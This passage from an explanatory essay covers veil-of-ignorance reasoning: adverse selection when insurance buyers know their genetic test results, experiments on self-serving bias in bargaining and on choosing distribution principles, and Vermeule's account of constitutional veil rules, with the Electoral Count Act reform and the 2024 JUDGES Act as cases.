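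In 2009, if everyone eligible had taken every relevant test, about 0.1 per cent of the population would have known they were high-risk, far below the threshold. Huntington's disease is too rare to matter on its own, since only about one person in 10,000 carries the gene.

### Tests for common diseases

Most serious illnesses do not come from one gene, so researchers now predict them with a polygenic index, which adds up the tiny effects of a million or more genetic variants. Azevedo and colleagues used records of nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a health research database, to estimate what would happen to critical illness insurance if buyers knew their own indexes and insurers could not use them.

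The model covers life insurance policies that people buy at 35 and keep until 65. Insurers can use facts such as age, weight, smoking and family history to put people with similar risks in one price class. Genetic indexes reveal large differences in risk within that class. For prostate cancer, the least accurate index expected in the future puts the risk at 0.4 per cent for men near the bottom of the class and 16.5 per cent for men near the top, yet all of them pay the same price.

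In a simulated market for heart disease cover, 30 per cent of people buy insurance when nobody has an index, and 21.4 per cent buy when everyone knows their current index. With the more accurate indexes expected in future, the market disappears. These declines assume that everybody takes the test, and Azevedo and colleagues caution that other models could give other results. They find little adverse selection if only 10 per cent of people take the test, however accurate the index is. At 50 per cent, the risk of collapse becomes serious if the indexes are accurate enough. Few people know their indexes now, and the real market is growing.

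Life insurance may be less exposed for now because existing genetic indexes predict lifespan poorly. How buyers will behave is also less clear. In a one-year trial with 148 healthy people, those who learned they had a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease were 5.76 times as likely to have changed their long-term care insurance as those who did not learn their result. The trial found no significant difference in life insurance purchases. Someone who expects an illness may want to leave more money to their family but also has to save for years without a salary.

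### When a legal veil holds

A ban on using genetic test results stops insurers from acting on them, but customers still know their own results. The ban prevents the loss that public results would cause, but it leaves the insurer in the same position as Ben, the baker whose partner had secretly accepted a job elsewhere. The law can restore a veil of ignorance only if customers cannot act on their private knowledge, or if too few customers have such knowledge to make a difference.

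Limiting how much insurance people can buy reduces the effect of carriers who know their status. Suppose that 20 per cent of the pool of 1,000 have taken the test, so that two carriers know their status and 198 people with clear results have left. If each carrier buys one policy, the premium is $1,247 and the pool survives. If each buys five, the premium rises to $2,222 and the untested people leave. Under the old Australian moratorium, insurers could guard against this by asking for results when someone wanted a large policy, and under the British code they still can. The new Australian act removes this protection. That seems manageable while few people know their risks, but it makes the act more fragile if testing spreads. The government will review the ban after five years. Oster and colleagues noted that lawmakers rarely write such laws to expire when genetic information improves.

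The exception for good news could also weaken the Australian ban. It lets a woman whose father had Huntington's disease show a clear result to avoid paying extra for her family history. But if all 990 people with clear results showed them to get a discount, only the ten carriers would still pay the full price. The insurer could identify them without asking them anything, and the full price would have to rise to cover their claims.

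People could also sign before they take the test. A person who already has a long-term policy at a fixed price can learn the result without losing cover, and the insurer knows that the result didn't influence the decision to buy. This requires people to buy early, and some will already know too much about their risk from their parents' illnesses. The alternative is to make everyone join, as public health insurance often does. In the pool of 1,000, that would keep the premium at $1,000 whatever anyone knew. The 990 with clear results would pay for the other ten, and would have a reason to object to terms that they would have accepted before the test.

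## Experiments that vary when people learn their role

People with clear genetic results have a sound, selfish reason to object to the insurance pool, whereas the bakery partners would also have quarrelled because of self-serving bias. Self-interest and bias are hard to separate outside a laboratory because people usually learn their side and their interests at the same moment. Researchers separated them with a mock lawsuit in which everyone knew their side by the time they bargained, so their interests and leverage did not vary. The researchers varied only whether people knew their side when they first read the evidence.

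### The motorcycle case

The case came from Texas. A car had run into the back of a motorcycle at a junction with poor sight lines, and the motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000. Nobody else had seen the collision. The driver admitted drinking earlier that day, but the evidence on whether it had affected him was mixed. The motorcyclist may have been careless too, and under Texas law he would get nothing if he was more at fault than the driver.

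Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave this case to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. They randomly assigned each student to be plaintiff or defendant, then paired them off. Both sides read the same material and knew the other side had it too. The researchers told them that a judge had also read it and ruled. According to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, the "judge" was really an expert in civil litigation who had put a value on the case. Each student then wrote down a guess at the judge's award and a figure for a fair settlement.

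They then bargained. Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, give the rules for a later version of the experiment. The defendant received $10, and each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of that money. The pair had thirty minutes, divided into six rounds. In each round, both sides submitted offers at the same time. If the offers overlapped, the case settled halfway between them. If they didn't, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair had no deal after the sixth round, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and by then each side had lost $25,000 in fees.

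A plaintiff who went to the judge kept $5,560 after fees, and the defendant paid $55,560 in total, so any first-round settlement between those figures would have left both better off. But the students did not know the award and had to guess it. If both cared only about the money, ignored risk and trusted their own guesses, they could still agree as long as the plaintiff's guess was not too far above the defendant's. The range of settlements both would accept narrowed with each round, because settling could not recover the fees they had already paid.

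| Round | Fees each side can still avoid | Widest gap between guesses that leaves room for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |

In the 1993 experiment, plaintiffs on average guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher. These are big differences for a case worth $30,560, and they came from assigning roles at random. Still, a pair with the average gap had room for a deal in each of the first four rounds. Pairs whose figures were further apart took longer to settle and were more likely to reach no agreement.

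This pattern doesn't prove that bias causes the failures, because a stubborn person might both guess high and bargain hard. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same four researchers tested whether bias was the cause by varying when students learned their role. All the students read the case, wrote down their two figures and then bargained. Some learned their role before reading the case, and others only just before bargaining.

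About 28 per cent of the early-role pairs failed to settle, compared with about 6 per cent of the late-role pairs, though both bargained for the same money under the same rules. The guesses were roughly $18,500 apart in the early-role pairs and $7,000 apart in the late-role pairs. The $7,000 gap can only be chance, since those students guessed before they had a side, so the settlement rates are the more telling result. Autor points out that the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter after allowing for differences in what the students believed. One would expect this if early roles make settlement less likely by distorting beliefs.

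The late-role students had also written down an estimate before they had any reason to bias it. The experiment does not show whether they settled more often because they had read the evidence impartially or because they were reluctant to depart from what they had written. Autor's hypothesis allows for both, since he expects people to find it easier to interpret evidence in their own favor than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

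### How a role changes the evidence

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes three ways in which knowing one's side could distort a judgement of what is fair. People may take in the evidence selectively as they read, which psychologists call selective encoding. They may read it evenly but later remember more of what helps their side. Or they may remember all of it and give the helpful parts more weight.

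The best-known illustration of selective encoding is a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a bad-tempered football game between their universities. The Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many fouls as their own, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number on each side. Stark and Milyavsky report that in the motorcycle case, students remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other and expected a judge to find their own arguments better.

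People can read evidence in two ways only if it is complicated. In a second experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein gave some negotiators extra background about a dispute, and the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome moved further apart. So sharing more facts can make agreement harder if people already know which side they are on.

Even simple facts can make agreement harder if they suggest a second standard of fairness. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets that set each player's chance of winning a prize. In one version, one player could win $20 and the other only $5. An even split of the tickets gives them average winnings of $10 and $2.50, while giving 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player gives each of them $4. The $20 player argued for equal tickets and the $5 player for equal winnings.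 Pairs more often failed to agree when the $5 player knew both prizes.

Thompson and Loewenstein's first experiment shows what such a disagreement can cost. They asked 21 pairs of business students to settle a wage dispute at a small steel firm. The pairs exchanged written offers without speaking, and after two days without agreement a strike began that cost both sides more every day. On average, students on the union side thought a fair hourly wage was $10.61, and those on the management side thought it was $10.46. That difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted a little over seven days, and a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes.

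If selective encoding fully explained the bias, people who learned their side only after reading would show none. Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, tested this by varying when negotiators in a simulated wage dispute learned their role. Negotiators' judgements of a fair settlement favoured their own side most when they could have read selectively, but a significant bias remained when selective reading was impossible. Memory and weighting are the obvious candidates to explain the remaining bias, since both can be affected as soon as someone has a side.

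If two firms study the facts together before either knows who will gain, they are less likely to quarrel later. But each could still come to favour a different reading of the facts once it knows its position. They are better protected if they also agree on the terms, or at least on a standard for judging them, before they learn their positions.

### A smaller effect the second time

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading the case, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. They then ran a Bayesian analysis, which calculates how much new data should change confidence in rival explanations. It shifted most of the credibility to the explanation that timing makes no difference.

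Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call their replication successful and attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect. Their explanation is reasonable, because a test of this kind can compare no effect with an effect as large as the original, and a real but small effect may then look closer to no effect. But calling the replication successful is generous, since it supports the direction of the 1995 finding but gives little reason to expect a drop in failures from 28 per cent to 6. The evidence on the mechanism is more encouraging, because the way students weighed the legal arguments in their own favour completely accounted for the effect of early roles on settlement.

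Law schools teach students to see both sides of an argument, but in one experiment law students were still more likely to predict a win for the side they had argued. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 students in six semesters of a course on company law. They argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student speaking for the government, one for the accused and one acting as a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards all three predicted who would win. Although the students had spent 40 minutes or less on their side of the case, over half of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had spoken against it. The justices were in between.

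In one semester, Spamann's students learned their roles five days ahead, before they read the relevant law. In the other five semesters, they learned them in class, after they had studied the law but before they read about the case itself. The bias was larger among the students who learned their roles late. This is consistent with the motorcycle experiments, because the late-role students there had also read the facts before learning their roles. The result suggests that general knowledge of the rules does little to prevent bias in people who already have a role when they read the facts. However, the timing was not randomized across semesters, and the students who learned their roles early also had much longer materials.

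Spamann also cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions lean towards their own clients. Lawyers have some choice about which cases to take, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of their role as well as an experiment would. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of about 2,000 California civil trials in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants did worse at trial than the settlement they had turned down. These mistakes cost plaintiffs an average of $43,100 and defendants an average of $1.14 million. Those rates overstate the bias, because turning down an offer can be a sensible gamble even when it ends badly. In an experiment they also describe, offering €100 for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias.

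The bias also appears among professional negotiators. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides justify their demands by pointing to pay in comparable districts, so the researchers asked each side which districts it considered comparable. The study links self-serving answers to failed negotiations. Autor warns that some answers may have been tactical, and that a survey, unlike an experiment, cannot rule out other causes.

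### Writing down the weak points

People can't forget which side they are on, and if learning it early distorts their judgement, explaining the distortion to them doesn't correct it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people who had heard about the bias expected their opponent to suffer from it but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Making people argue against themselves did work. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. After reading the case, half of them also read a short text explaining that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge. The text asked them to list those weaknesses. The other side did not see the list.

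| | No list (26 pairs) | List of own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Average gap between guesses at the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In this experiment, the ten pairs that did not settle had guesses $41,800 apart on average, compared with $6,562 for the pairs that settled. By the calculation above, two people that far apart had room for a deal only in the first round.

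Only nine pairs failed to agree without the list and one with it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The text may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. In the version Stark and Milyavsky reproduce, students read that plaintiffs in earlier experiments had typically given figures $20,000 higher than defendants had.

Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they thought too suggestive and tried the exercise on 468 students from twelve American law schools, who this time acted as lawyers for the two sides. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award but did not remove the bias in what they thought would be a fair settlement. Students who strongly preferred clear answers to ambiguous ones showed more bias of both kinds.

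This partial success is a problem for the remedy because people reject offers they think are unfair. A plaintiff might accept that a judge would give her $30,000 and still feel that she deserves $50,000. Stark and Milyavsky did not measure whether their students settled more often. They also mention a study in which listing weaknesses did not reduce practising lawyers' overconfidence. Its researchers suggested that people who care more about the result of a real case may be harder to sway.

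Fair personal treatment may also make agreement easier. *Effects of Interactional Justice on Egocentric Bias in Resource Allocation Decisions* reports a negotiation experiment in which it led to less bias, quicker settlements and fewer stalemates. The benefit disappeared in another experiment when people could attribute the fair treatment to outside causes.

### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

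The students in the motorcycle case argued over a sum of money under rules that someone else had written. Other experiments come closer to Rawls and Harsanyi by asking people to choose the rule itself. In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began asking groups of five students to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The students learned which income they would get only afterwards, and the researchers paid them accordingly.

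A group could choose to maximize the lowest income, which is close to Rawls's view, or the average income, which is close to Harsanyi's. It could also choose to maximize the average subject to a condition, such as a guaranteed minimum income or a limit on the gap between rich and poor. The groups nearly always reached agreement. Most chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle.

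Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed over two invented societies, one with welfare levels of 12, 9 and 3 and the other with levels of 7, 6 and 5. A group can choose the first society, which has the higher average, if it sets the minimum at 3 but not if it sets it at 4. Most of the disagreement then becomes a question of how high to set the minimum, and people who do not know which position they will have can negotiate a number more easily than a philosophical principle.

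These groups show that people can agree behind a veil, but measuring the veil's effect requires a comparison with people who know their position. Five studies published in 2023, with 2,508 participants in all, compared people who knew whether they were well or badly placed in a group with people who did not. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group's members, and their choice affected their own rewards. Those who did not know their position were consistently more likely to choose a principle under which the assistant would give priority to the worst-off, whether the researchers described the situation in words or had people play it out in an immersive game.

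Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the choices. Fear of ending up at the bottom was the obvious explanation, since a cautious person behind a veil would choose a rule that protects the person in last place. It would also fit Hirshleifer's account of early agreement as insurance. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often, without prompting, when they explained their choice. This is limited evidence, because people do not always know why they did something, but it suggests that not knowing one's position can change what people try to achieve as well as how they protect themselves.

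The studies are also relevant to reneging. In a later round, participants learned how the assistant would affect them, which gave some a selfish reason to change their minds. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. Participants who kept to their choice gave up small rewards, whereas Ben stood to lose $150,000.

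The results of the two sets of experiments do not match exactly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups mostly passed over the principle closest to Rawls's. The experiments offered different options, and people often choose a compromise when they can. Reaching a unanimous decision after talking with four other people also differs from choosing alone. Neither set shows that people behind a veil all want the same thing, and their choices seem to depend a good deal on the options they are given.

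### From ten dollars to a treaty

In the motorcycle experiments, the researchers could hide people's roles until the last minute, which is rarely possible in real disputes. As Babcock and colleagues point out, someone in a road accident knows from the outset whether he is likely to sue or be sued. The pairs who learned their roles late are therefore a better model for a contract about future disputes than for peace talks. A company in a dispute can still copy part of the experiment by asking an adviser to value the case without telling her which side hired her.

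The stakes were also small. Defendants in the version Autor describes had $10 to lose. Babcock and colleagues say that students behaved much the same whether they played for money or for points towards a grade, but neither comes close to the stakes of a lawsuit that could bankrupt a firm. Higher stakes might make people check their judgement more carefully, or might make them more attached to their side, as the failure of the list with practising lawyers suggests.

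The pairs also knew that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide and each side would pay the same known fees. Rival states often have no such judge, and what each gets without a deal depends partly on its strength. Most of the experiments gave both sides equal leverage, so they reveal little about its effects. In Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, a strike could cost one side more than the other, and unequal costs pushed the two sides' ideas of fairness further apart. This suggests that bias may be worse between unequal powers, though classroom experiments can't show how much worse.

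Organisations also negotiate through other people, but hiring a negotiator does not protect them from this bias. Spamann's results show that advocates adopt their side's view within an hour, even when they have no stake of their own. A large company may also refuse a reasonable settlement to avoid encouraging other claims, and Babcock and colleagues say they do not know how such motives would interact with the bias.

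In a later bargaining experiment, some players had gained an advantage at their partner's expense before the negotiation started. The losers thought they deserved compensation and the winners disagreed, so these pairs were less likely to settle. The two sides' views of fairness were closer when a player's earlier loss had nothing to do with the current partner. Two governments with a long history of grievances may therefore already have the slanted views that an early agreement is supposed to prevent, even about a technology that is new to both.

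Most of this evidence comes from American students. *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation* predicts that self-serving judgements of fairness will be more common in individualistic cultures such as the United States, where people try to stand out. If that is right, an American negotiator may be more biased than one from a less individualistic country, and would probably be slower to notice the difference.

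## Rules in the United States Constitution that hide who will gain

Researchers can keep students from learning which side they are on until they have read a case. Legislators already know their party and state, but a rule can still make it hard for them to tell which choice will help their party or state. Vermeule calls this a veil rule and argues that the United States Constitution contains several, most of them aimed at Congress.

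In some simple cases outside constitutional law, people know who they are but not who will gain from their choice. An official who regulates the stock market may have to put her shares in a blind trust, whose manager trades without telling her, so she cannot tell whether a decision will make her richer. A teacher who marks papers without names can't favour a pupil, and an orchestra that holds auditions behind a screen can't favour a friend.

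Buchanan and Tullock relied on uncertainty among the people who write a constitution. Vermeule asks whether the finished constitution can create the same uncertainty among the legislators who work under it. He doesn't need to settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi, because the abuses he has in mind, such as punishing political enemies for acts that were legal at the time, are wrong under any plausible view of impartiality. He also says he is interpreting the clauses, not explaining what caused them, so he doesn't have to show that the framers thought in terms of veils of ignorance. But he cannot show by interpretation that the clauses change how anyone votes.

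### Making sure that the decision-maker cannot gain

Conflict-of-interest rules have the same purpose as veil rules, but they make a decision-maker sure that she won't gain, whereas veil rules leave her unsure whether she will. For example, a judge may not decide a case in which he has money at stake.

In 1791, the French assembly drafting a constitution adopted Robespierre's proposal to bar its own members from the first legislature elected under it. The members then had no personal reason to give that legislature too much power. Vermeule notes that the obvious veil rule would have been to choose the new legislators by lot. But a lottery among the drafters alone would not have helped much, since each of them would still have had a chance of a seat and a reason to make it powerful. A veil stops people from favouring themselves over each other, but they can still favour their own group over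 outsiders.

Sometimes the easiest way to remove a conflict of interest is to replace the person who has it. When the Senate tries a president, the chief justice presides instead of the vice president, who would become president after a conviction. The Constitution could have let the vice president preside and then barred him from the succession, but a conviction would then have given the country, at best, its third choice as president.

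James Madison, who did much to shape the Constitution, thought selfish motives could not be removed in practice. He preferred to divide power among institutions whose members' ambitions would check each other. Vermeule accepts this as the main safeguard and treats veil rules as a supplement.

### Writing the rule early, and writing it for everyone

The simplest way to hide who will gain is to make rules prospective, so that they govern only later events. The Ex Post Facto Clauses forbid Congress and the states from punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, or increasing the punishment afterwards. If legislators could make past acts criminal, they would know whom they were punishing. Since 1798, the Supreme Court has applied these clauses only to criminal law, though other clauses sometimes bar retroactive civil laws.

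Laws on presidential succession follow the same logic. The Constitution lets Congress provide by law for some cases in which a president dies or cannot serve. If Congress legislates before there is a vacancy, its members can't easily tell whose friends the law will help. They could write a perfectly clear law after a president's death, but they would be choosing between people they knew.

Generality means writing a rule for everyone rather than for chosen people. The Bill of Attainder Clauses prevent legislatures from punishing named people or groups without a trial. A legislator who must write a law in general terms runs some risk that he or an ally will one day break it.

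Vermeule uses three imaginary laws against theft to show why the Constitution needs both requirements. The verdicts below cover only these clauses, not other objections to executing thieves.

| Who would be put to death | General? | Prospective? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who steals from now on | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| Anyone who has stolen in the past, when the penalty was lighter or there was none | Yes | No | Breaks the Ex Post Facto Clause |
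| Anyone with one particular surname who steals from now on, when only one person has that name and there is no other law against theft | No | Yes | Almost certainly a bill of attainder |

The law about past thefts applies to everybody, but a legislator can check whether he and his friends have ever stolen anything. The law about the surname concerns the future, but a legislator with a different surname knows it won't apply to him.

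Even a general, prospective law can burden a predictable group. Vermeule gives the example of a law that forbids epileptics to operate dangerous machinery without a licence. A legislator who does not have epilepsy can be fairly sure that it will never apply to him. If courts struck down every law about a group that people cannot enter or leave, they would also strike down sensible safety rules, so they look instead at whether the purpose is to punish. The clauses also restrict burdens more than benefits, so Congress can often reward a named person when it could not punish one.

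### Rules that last

Vermeule's next tactic, durability, works because people find it hard to predict their own interests far ahead. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason warned rich delegates that some of their descendants would soon be poor, and said that selfishness itself should lead them to protect every class. Gouverneur Morris asked how a delegate could know which state he or his children would live in a year later.

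Writers have extended this argument to constitutional amendments, which are hard to pass and therefore hard to undo, and to precedent, the practice of courts following their earlier decisions. A court that protects a left-wing speaker today may have to protect a right-wing one later, so its judges have a reason to choose a principle they could accept in both cases.

Vermeule doubts that this works well. People usually care more about the near future and know more about it. If a rule will clearly help them this year and they can only guess at its effects in twenty years, they can reasonably ignore the later effects. Despite the speeches by Mason and Morris, delegates from large and small states in 1787 often pursued their states' short-term interests, and the Convention had to settle major questions partly by open bargaining. Vermeule cites a study by Robert McGuire that found a correlation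 between delegates' votes and their constituents' economic interests.

Decision-makers can also avoid being bound by their own decisions. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida and in effect decided a presidential election, but said that its reasoning applied only to the present circumstances. The justices in the majority therefore had less reason to worry about how future litigants might use it.

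Later decision-makers can weaken a precedent by reinterpreting it. Some scholars argued that Republicans who wanted to impeach a Democratic president in 1998 would hold back, because Democrats might one day use the same standard against a Republican. Vermeule replies that restraint would gain Republicans nothing if they expected Democrats to twist the precedent anyway. A durable rule hides who will gain only if people believe it will still bind them once the winners are known.

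### Rules that take effect later

Delaying when a law takes effect addresses this weakness by removing the near future from the decision. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. Madison proposed the amendment in 1789, and the states completed its ratification in 1992. Voters could punish greedy members even without it, since Congress must publish its laws and spending. In Vermeule's account, the amendment's special effect is to make members who might lose their seats unsure whether they or the rivals who replace them will receive a pay rise.

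Suppose the House votes to raise its members' pay by $10,000 a year with one year left in their two-year term. The table shows each member's average gain in this term and the next.

| Chance of serving next term | If the rise starts now | If it starts after the election |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | $29,000 | $19,000 |
| 50 per cent | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| None, because the member is retiring | $10,000 | $0 |

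The delay costs each of them $10,000, but the member with a safe seat keeps about two thirds of the gain and faces hardly any uncertainty. Most senators face even less, because only about a third of them are up for reelection at any one House election, and the others can collect the pay rise without running again first.

The Emoluments Clause also works by delay. If Congress creates a federal office or raises its pay, members serving at the time cannot take the office until the terms for which they were elected have ended. A president might promise the job to a senator in return for a vote, but either of them may be out of power by the end of the term, so the promise is worth less. A permanent bar would have been a conflict-of-interest rule, but several delegates feared that broad bars would keep talented, ambitious people out of Congress, and Madison proposed the narrower one as a compromise.

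A fixed date doesn't hide who will gain. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. In 1807, when everyone could see who would gain and lose, Congress passed a ban that took effect in 1808. A delay can hide this only if it starts when legislators make their decision.

### Why not draw lots?

The most direct way to keep people from knowing who will gain is to choose at random. American law uses lotteries to select jury pools, assign judges to cases and hand out scarce resources such as radio frequencies, but Vermeule finds no open use of them in the Constitution. Scholars have suggested some, including John McGinnis's proposal that lower-court judges, drawn at random, take turns sitting as the Supreme Court. The judges who chose which cases to hear would not know which judges would decide them.

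The framers almost certainly knew about choosing officials by lot, because ancient Greece and Rome chose some that way and many of the delegates had a classical education. Vermeule tentatively adopts the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that people avoid lotteries, even where they would be sensible, because they dislike admitting that reason cannot settle a question. A practical objection is that if the law assigned members of Congress to random districts at each election, they would have less reason to favour any one district, but also less reason to learn what its people needed.

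### Counting electoral votes

Congress has sometimes written a rule when neither party could tell whom it would help, though the Constitution did not require this. In a presidential election, the voters in each state choose electors, who cast the formal votes, and Congress then meets to count them. In 1876 three states each sent two rival lists of electors. Congress could not agree on which to count and set up a commission, and Rutherford B. Hayes became president although he had lost the popular vote. Sunstein (2023) recounts in *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"* that members of Congress concluded that people would put party before country in a disputed election, a tendency one senator called "party nature".

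Congress debated a permanent rule for counting electoral votes for years. In 1886 Senator John Sherman told his colleagues that they were considering the bill at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Congress passed it as the Electoral Count Act the next year. Sherman's remark, which Vermeule quotes in a footnote, is good evidence that at least one legislator saw the timing this way, but it doesn't show that the timing won votes.

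The act was complicated and left much unclear. In January 2021 President Donald Trump pressed his vice president, Mike Pence, who presided over the count, to reject some states' votes. According to Sunstein, Pence had no such power even under the old act. Congress reformed the act in December 2022 to state that the vice president's role is merely "ministerial", with no discretion over which votes count. Before the reform, one member of each house could force a debate on a state's votes, but an objection now needs the support of a fifth of each house.

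The reform also requires states to appoint electors under laws passed before election day, which is a prospectivity rule. Under the old act, a state legislature could decide how to appoint electors if the election had "failed". In 2020, Trump asked a federal court to send Wisconsin's election to its legislature. The legislators would have known which candidate each rule would help.

Supporters of the reform argued much as Sherman had. In testimony published by the Senate Rules Committee, Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, said that changing the act would not favour either party. Berry, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that neither party could predict who would control Congress or the vice presidency. That was true in the long run, but everyone knew in 2022 that Kamala Harris, a Democrat, was due to preside over the next count. This gave Republicans a selfish reason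 to limit the vice president's role, and Democrats remembered 2021. The two parties may have agreed on this point because each could see a benefit, rather than because neither knew who would gain. The final House vote of 225 to 201 does not show how much support the reform had, because Congress had attached it to a large spending bill, according to Ballotpedia's *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act of 2022*.

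According to Notre Dame Magazine's *Ballot Measures*, the senators who drafted the reform wanted it to last another hundred years. It may not bind a Congress that wants to ignore it. Sunstein thinks the strongest constitutional objection to both the reform and the original act is that one Congress cannot bind the next, and some members who voted for the original act saw it only as a moral obligation. He hopes members will follow the reform voluntarily, even if they regard it only as a statement of good practice. Members will be most tempted to set it aside when they have just learned that it makes their candidate lose.

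### Sixty-six judgeships

A bill to add federal judges comes closer to a test, because its terms stayed the same while the parties learned who would win the presidency. Presidents nominate federal judges, who serve for life, so each party prefers new posts to open when its own president is in office. The JUDGES Act of 2024 would have created 66 judgeships in stages from 21 January 2025, the day after the next president took office, until 2035, according to the Congressional Record's *Judicial Understaffing Delays Getting Emergencies Solved Act of 2024* (2024). The winners of the 2024, 2028 and 2032 elections would have filled 25, 21 and 20 of the posts, respectively.

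The Senate, where Democrats had the majority, passed the bill by unanimous consent on 1 August 2024, according to U.S. Courts. House Republican leaders did not bring it to a vote until after Trump won the election. The House passed it on 12 December by 236 votes to 173. The Washington Times (2024) reports that 29 Democrats voted for it and two Republicans against, so 171 Democrats opposed it. President Joe Biden vetoed it eleven days later.

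The parties disagree about what happened. Bloomberg Government's *White House Threatens to Veto Bill Adding US Trial Judges* quotes Jerrold Nadler, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, as saying that his party's support had depended on a deal to pass the bill before election day, while neither side knew who would fill the first seats. Courthouse News' *Republicans breathe new life into judgeships bill, but Democrats remain skeptical* (2025) reports that Republicans blamed a busy schedule for the delay. In a statement from the Office of the Speaker (2024), Mike Johnson said that Democrats had backed the bill in August because they expected Harris to win. If so, they were more like Hirshleifer's horse owners, who each expected to win the race, than like his farmers.

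Biden (2024), in *Message to the Senate on the President's Veto of S. 4199*, gave other reasons. He said the House had acted hastily without settling how to allocate the judgeships, and that some would go to states whose senators had tried to keep existing posts vacant. But the allocation was the same in August, when no senator blocked the bill. The election better explains the change, though Democrats may also have voted no because they felt Republicans had broken a promise.

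The election settled who would fill 25 of the posts. The other 41 still depended on elections four and eight years away, but most House Democrats rejected the package. Darrell Issa, the bill's Republican sponsor, argued that both parties would get to appoint judges unless one held the White House and the Senate for a decade. His opponents seem to have given much more weight to the appointments they could already predict. Uncertainty about the later appointments did little to offset a clear short-term loss, which fits Vermeule's doubts about durability.

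A gap in the bill's design also let House leaders wait for the election and pass the bill only if they liked the result, because the Senate's vote in August did not commit the House. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, complained of "heads I win, tails you lose". A clause cancelling the bill unless both houses passed it before the election would have removed the reason to wait. After the veto, Raskin said that new judgeships should be delayed, according to Daily Journal's *GOP revives federal judgeship expansion bill as Democrats push for delay*. A delay could again have hidden who would fill the new seats.

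Congress has also agreed to create judgeships when it knew which president would fill them. The Hill's *Biden takes heat for vetoing bill that would add new judgeships* quotes Robert Conrad, who runs the federal courts' administration, as saying that Congress had a long record of creating judgeships for sitting presidents to fill. Not knowing who will gain can make such agreements easier, but parties can also reach them by bargaining openly or putting the courts' needs first.

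### What a veil costs

Veil rules increase neutrality by limiting what decision-makers know, and the loss of information can be serious. If every law took effect ten years after Congress passed it, legislators would find it hard to favour themselves, but every law in force would have been written without knowledge of the past ten years. Similarly, as Vermeule points out, a regulator who used to work in an industry understands it better than an outsider does, but probably still has friends there. Bans on giving insurers genetic test results also make insurers worse at judging risk. Some treaties include review clauses so that the parties can use what they learn later.

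Vermeule thinks that this trade-off is real but could explain any pattern of veil rules, since somebody could always say that information was more valuable in the places without them. He is more interested in how veil rules reduce motivation, or what the framers called "energy". People work harder when they expect to gain, so a legislature that cannot tell whom a law will benefit will probably pass fewer laws. Private agreements may have the same problem. When Anna and Ben open their bakery, they have little reason to fight over the buyout clause, but also little reason to bring it up.

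This would explain why the Constitution restrains Congress with veil rules but applies few of them to the president. A president can pardon a friend after the crime, and prosecutors can wait until people have broken a law and then choose whom to charge. The Constitution could have required both to follow general rules announced in advance. But the framers feared busy legislatures, which in the 1780s had kept changing the rules of property and contract, and they wanted a vigorous president. Alexander Hamilton hoped that personal ambition would make presidents govern actively. On this reading, the framers accepted some self-interested decisions by presidents because they wanted presidents to get things done.

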